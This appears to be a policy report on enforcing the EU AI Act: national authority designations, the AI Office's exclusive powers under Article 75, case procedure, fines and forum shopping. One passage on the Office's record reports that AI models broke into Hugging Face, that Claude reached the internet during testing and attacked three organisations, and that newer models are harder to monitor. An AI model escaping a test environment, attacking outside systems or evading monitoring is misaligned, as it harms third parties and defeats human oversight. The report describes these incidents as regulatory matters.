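Counting the authorities is hard because a government may have announced one without giving it legal powers, or the authority may have those powers but not have started work. Portugal, for example, announced in September 2025 that its communications regulator would enforce the Act, but had still not identified a notifying authority by June 2026.

According to Pinto, ten days before the deadline of 2 August 2025, 21 of the 27 member states had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced their authorities. By March 2026 the Commission's list of single points of contact had eight names (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In April, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of the eight, those of Spain, Luxembourg and Slovenia, with an asterisk to show that the national decision was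 not final.

That list is a poor measure of readiness. It left out Finland and Hungary, which had appointed their authorities by then, and included Latvia, where in June the Future of Life Institute could still find only a report with recommendations. As of 17 June, the institute counted nine states with both kinds of authority designated, twelve partway there and six with none: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Germany's law raised the nine to ten in July. Poland may have followed, since its lower house had passed a bill on 11 June.

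Two other counts differ widely because they measure other things. CMS counts about 2,000 market surveillance authorities and concludes that every state met the deadline. Its total includes bodies that already policed other products, such as Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira, which acquire AI duties only if the goods they check contain AI. Their inclusion doesn't show that a government has decided who will supervise hiring software. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 72 bodies in the 27 member states and three neighbouring countries as of 1 September, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. Two thirds of the countries divide the work among several regulators. The list seems to include some plans as well as appointments, because it classes Austria and Belgium as centralised although neither had appointed anyone as of June.

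Sources conflict on Denmark. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the nine because a law in force since 2 August 2025 made the Agency for Digital Government the coordinating authority and gave market surveillance roles to the data protection authority and the court administration. But on 6 August 2026, four days after the transparency duties began to apply, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) quoted the responsible ministry as saying it was still working on appointing supervisors. A bill to set up supervision had lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that people who come across an unlabelled deepfake have no real way to complain.

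The most likely explanation is that the 2025 law covers the banned practices, the only rules national authorities had to enforce at the time, and that the lapsed bill would have added the rest. If so, Denmark has designated authorities for only part of the Act and should not count as fully ready. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year.

The Commission can take a state to court for failing to designate an authority, after a formal infringement procedure, but it has much less leverage over a state that designates one and then neglects it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states compared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, so some authorities have evidently begun work.

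None of these counts covers the authorities' staff or budgets, which would be a better guide to future enforcement than the number of laws passed. When Germany's law cleared its upper house in July, the TÜV-Verband, which represents the country's testing and certification companies, welcomed the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur in its press release *KI-MIG* and called on the agency to build capacity quickly. Governments' next reports to the Commission on money and staff are due in August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules on hiring begin to apply.

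## The case for central enforcement, and what the AI Office now covers

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the AI Act that would create an EU regulator, the "European Artificial Intelligence Office". It would be an independent body with its own legal personality, a secretariat and a seat in Brussels. The whole text passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, though few members were probably voting mainly on the regulator. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, Parliament's lead negotiators, then took the text into talks with the member states' governments.

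The proposed body would have had modest powers. It could have issued opinions, mediated between national authorities that disagreed, monitored the largest models and coordinated joint investigations into breaches that affected at least 45 million people. National authorities would have kept the power to investigate. Parliament's text also kept a lead authority for cross-border cases, but it would have been the one in the country where the breach took place, so a company could not have picked its regulator by choosing where to put its headquarters.

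Governments preferred a board of national representatives. The deal of December 2023 created one and put the Commission in charge of enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission set up the AI Office within its own administration in January 2024, before the Act became law. Cost and speed were probably the deciding reasons, since a new agency would have needed a separate budget and a long time to hire, while the Commission already had officials working on AI. The Office has much stronger powers than the one Parliament proposed, but much less independence. The Act requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the Office needs more powers, so the Commission will be assessing its own department.

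### The 2026 dispute over Article 75

The original Article 75 let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it was based on. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making that power exclusive and extending it to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

Parliament and the governments then roughly swapped their 2023 positions. The governments accepted the Commission's exclusive power, while Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to act when the AI Office did not. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a negotiating note of 17 April, describes this as their only difference on the Office's role and asks governments whether they could concede the point. The final regulation kept the exclusive power. National authorities can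 ask the Office to act, which may have been a concession to Parliament, but they cannot act in its place.

The argument for sector regulators shaped the exceptions to that power. According to the regulation's recitals, some systems stay with national authorities mainly because their sectors are already supervised.

### What the Office alone supervises

Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office has sole charge of two groups of systems:

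- AI systems based on a general-purpose model, where the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the model and the system.
- AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine. These are services that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

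Four kinds of system in the first group stay with national authorities:

- AI related to products under the EU product laws that the Act lists, such as medical devices and toys.
- AI used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply.
- AI provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, so far as it falls under Article 74(6), the Act's rule on financial supervision.
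- AI used in the administration of justice.

The text attaches the exceptions only to the first group. On a literal reading, an AI feature that a medical regulator would normally supervise could come under the AI Office if its provider built it into a very large platform. The legislators probably did not intend this.

The Office's exclusive power covers providers, but it covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's corporate group. A German employer that uses an American company's chatbot to rank applicants therefore remains under German supervision.

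| Case | Supervisor of the provider | Supervisor of an outside employer using it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot from the firm that made its model | AI Office | National authority |
| A start-up's product on another firm's model | National authorities for the product, AI Office for the model | National authority |
| ChatGPT since its designation | AI Office, on two grounds | National authority |

The first case is simple unless one of the exceptions applies. In the second, supervision of the product is split. If a start-up's CV sorter ranks women too low, the fault may lie in the start-up's own design or in the model it licensed, and no single regulator oversees both. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system without information about the model, it may ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever the Office considers relevant.

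ChatGPT would have come under the AI Office anyway, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. The Commission added a second ground on 31 August 2026 by designating ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The extra DSA duties, which include assessing risks to elections and minors, apply by January 2027.

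That designation rests on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and that the Commission does not appear to have separated search from ordinary chat. This could become a serious dispute under the DSA, but it makes little difference for the AI Act because the first ground covers ordinary chat too.

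The recitals make the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI in designated services, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. Officials may use information collected under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Putting the Commission in charge of both laws was supposed to make enforcement more coherent, but this restriction removes part of that benefit.

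### How the Office can run a case

Suppose the CV-sorting company in Dublin had built its tool on its own general-purpose model, and the high-risk rules already applied. The German authority could no longer open a case against the company, but it could send the AI Office a reasoned request through Germany's single point of contact if it had well-founded reasons to suspect a breach. The Office would have to take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, either say that it would use its powers or explain why it would not.

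The Office can also act on its own initiative or after a complaint, so the rejected applicant in Munich could try complaining to it, though she would have no more right to a decision there than in Germany.

It can ask the company for information by simple request or require it by formal decision. The company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if its answer is misleading.

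The AI Office's clearest advantage over national enforcement is in inspections. Its officials can enter premises anywhere in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms, whereas German officials would need Irish help to inspect a company in Ireland. If the company obstructs the AI Office's officials, the Irish authority must help them, with the police if necessary. Where Irish law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot question whether the investigation is needed or demand the Office's case file.

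A case can end without a finding of breach if the company offers commitments that satisfy the Office, which then makes them binding. The Office may reopen the case if the company breaks them or supplied false information, or if the facts change materially. This process could fix problems quickly, but it could also partly repeat the Irish regulator's reliance on settlements, with two improvements: the Office must publish each decision and can fine a company that breaks its commitments.

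Otherwise the Office sends the company its preliminary findings, then adopts a decision that orders the company to comply and can include a fine. The maximum fines are the same as those national authorities can impose. The Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a company to cooperate or comply. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that is about €1.4 million a day. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any of these fines.

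The Office has no deadline for finishing an investigation, only a limitation period of five years from the end of the breach. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft procedural rules of 12 October under which any of six investigative steps would restart those five years, up to a total of ten. Companies would see the evidence against them only through outside advisers.

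The Commission planned to adopt these rules by the end of 2026, and they still appear to be a draft. Public feedback closed on 9 November. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), dated ten days later, the Future of Life Institute broadly supports the draft but asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. The request seems sensible because employees of the big developers are likely to be among the Office's best sources.

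### The record since August 2026

The Commission first used its enforcement powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not say which companies received the requests.

In October the Commission sent more requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic had said that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many such incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that newer models are becoming technically harder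 to monitor.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this an investigation, but the Commission had not formally opened one by 6 December. That day, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

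A formal case would face a legal difficulty because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act covers such failures.

Four months of requests don't show that the Office is slow. In the Facebook case, the Irish regulator opened its inquiry promptly, and the long delay came afterwards. The Office's speed should be judged by how long it takes after opening a case, which nobody can know yet. The requests also concern general-purpose models, and there is no public record of the Office using its new powers over AI systems.

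The AI Office's capacity looks thin. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Some have urged more than quadrupling the unit, to 160 by 2030. Other parts of the Office can handle legal work, so 36 understates the total staff available for enforcement. But testing the most capable models requires scarce specialists whom the companies under investigation also want to hire.

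Under the Digital Omnibus, the Office should receive "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, but no particular sum is guaranteed. The Office can recover the full cost of a case from a company that broke the rules, but only after it has won. Fines go into the general EU budget.

In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and two other campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked for the Act's full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary, they also said that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for example about computing power and test results. Without it, the Office could still have to rely on the companies' claims even if it had full legal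 powers.

### One regulator that nobody can replace

Central enforcement ends forum shopping between countries for the systems it covers, because a company that moved from Dublin to Lisbon would keep the same supervisor. It also ends a smaller form of forum shopping, in which providers pick their own certifier. When one of these systems needs an outside assessment before sale, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body.

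Central enforcement could create a bottleneck. The EDPB and the EDPS warned in Joint Opinion 1/2026, on the Commission's proposal, that national authorities might be unable to act if the AI Office did not. Parliament's amendment would have dealt with this problem, but the final text mostly doesn't. A national authority will get an answer within four months, but if the answer is no, the regulation gives it no right to take over the case.

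In this respect the new arrangement is weaker than GDPR's one-stop shop, under which the EDPB can overrule the Irish regulator. The AI Board can't overrule the AI Office, and courts are much better at reviewing a regulator's decisions than at making it take one.

National authorities can still pursue deployers, and enough action against employers could make a discriminatory hiring tool very hard to sell. Data protection authorities also keep their GDPR powers over the same companies. But neither can use the AI Act to order the provider to repair its system, which is usually the remedy needed in a case like this.

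The Commission is also more exposed to political pressure than a data protection authority, because commissioners are politicians and the Commission negotiates with foreign governments on the EU's behalf. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the Commission is renewing its push for a global AI agreement and hopes to work with the new US Congress. It must also decide whether to open cases against two of America's most important AI companies. There is no public evidence that diplomacy has affected those decisions, but a company with allies in the US government has an obvious reason to try to use it that way. The body Parliament proposed in 2023 would have been better insulated from this pressure, but it would have had no power to impose fines.

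On balance, central supervision seems right for the largest developers. Few national authorities have the resources to test these developers' systems properly, and the Office can at least pool specialists. But the Act would have been better if it had kept Parliament's fallback, which let a willing national authority act after the Office declined. Some duplication would have been a minor problem compared with the risk that nobody acts.

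### Who gains, and who could change supervisor

Some companies gain much more than others. A large developer that sells chatbots built on its own models now has one supervisor for both, instead of 27 authorities for the same system. A start-up that licenses its model from another company may still have to deal with several national authorities when it sells across borders. A small European firm that trains its own general-purpose model would be supervised by the AI Office, which could be simpler or more intimidating, depending on how the Office treats small firms.

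Manufacturers are concerned instead about duplicate rules. Parliament proposed moving all the product laws in one part of the Act's annex, including those on medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery, to another part. That would largely have exempted those sectors from the Act's high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. Governments did not support so large a change, and the legislators moved only machinery. The AI Office's new role changes little for the other manufacturers, because the authorities they already deal with will still oversee the AI in their products.

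These interests are inferred from the text, and companies' lobbyists may have asked for something else. Broad trade associations such as DigitalEurope and Germany's Bitkom have members in several of these groups, so any "industry position" on central enforcement may serve some of these groups more than others.

The dividing line could also create a new kind of forum shopping, between Brussels and the member states. This is an inference from the wording of Article 75, and no company is known to have tried it. To leave the AI Office's supervision, a developer would have to sell its model or chatbot business to an independent owner, or build the chatbot on another company's model. Moving the model and chatbot into separate subsidiaries would not be enough, because the rule covers the whole group. Few large developers would give up that much to change regulator, and a designated platform would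 stay with the Office whatever model it used.

Smaller firms could switch much more cheaply. If the Dublin company replaced its own model with a licensed one, supervision of the new version would apparently pass from the AI Office to national authorities. Software firms often change models for price or quality, so a regulator would struggle to prove that the company had switched to escape a case. It would be even harder to decide who supervises a product that sends some questions to the firm's own model and others to a competitor's. Article 75 does not specify how much of a system must rest on the in-house model, or what happens to an open investigation when the model changes.
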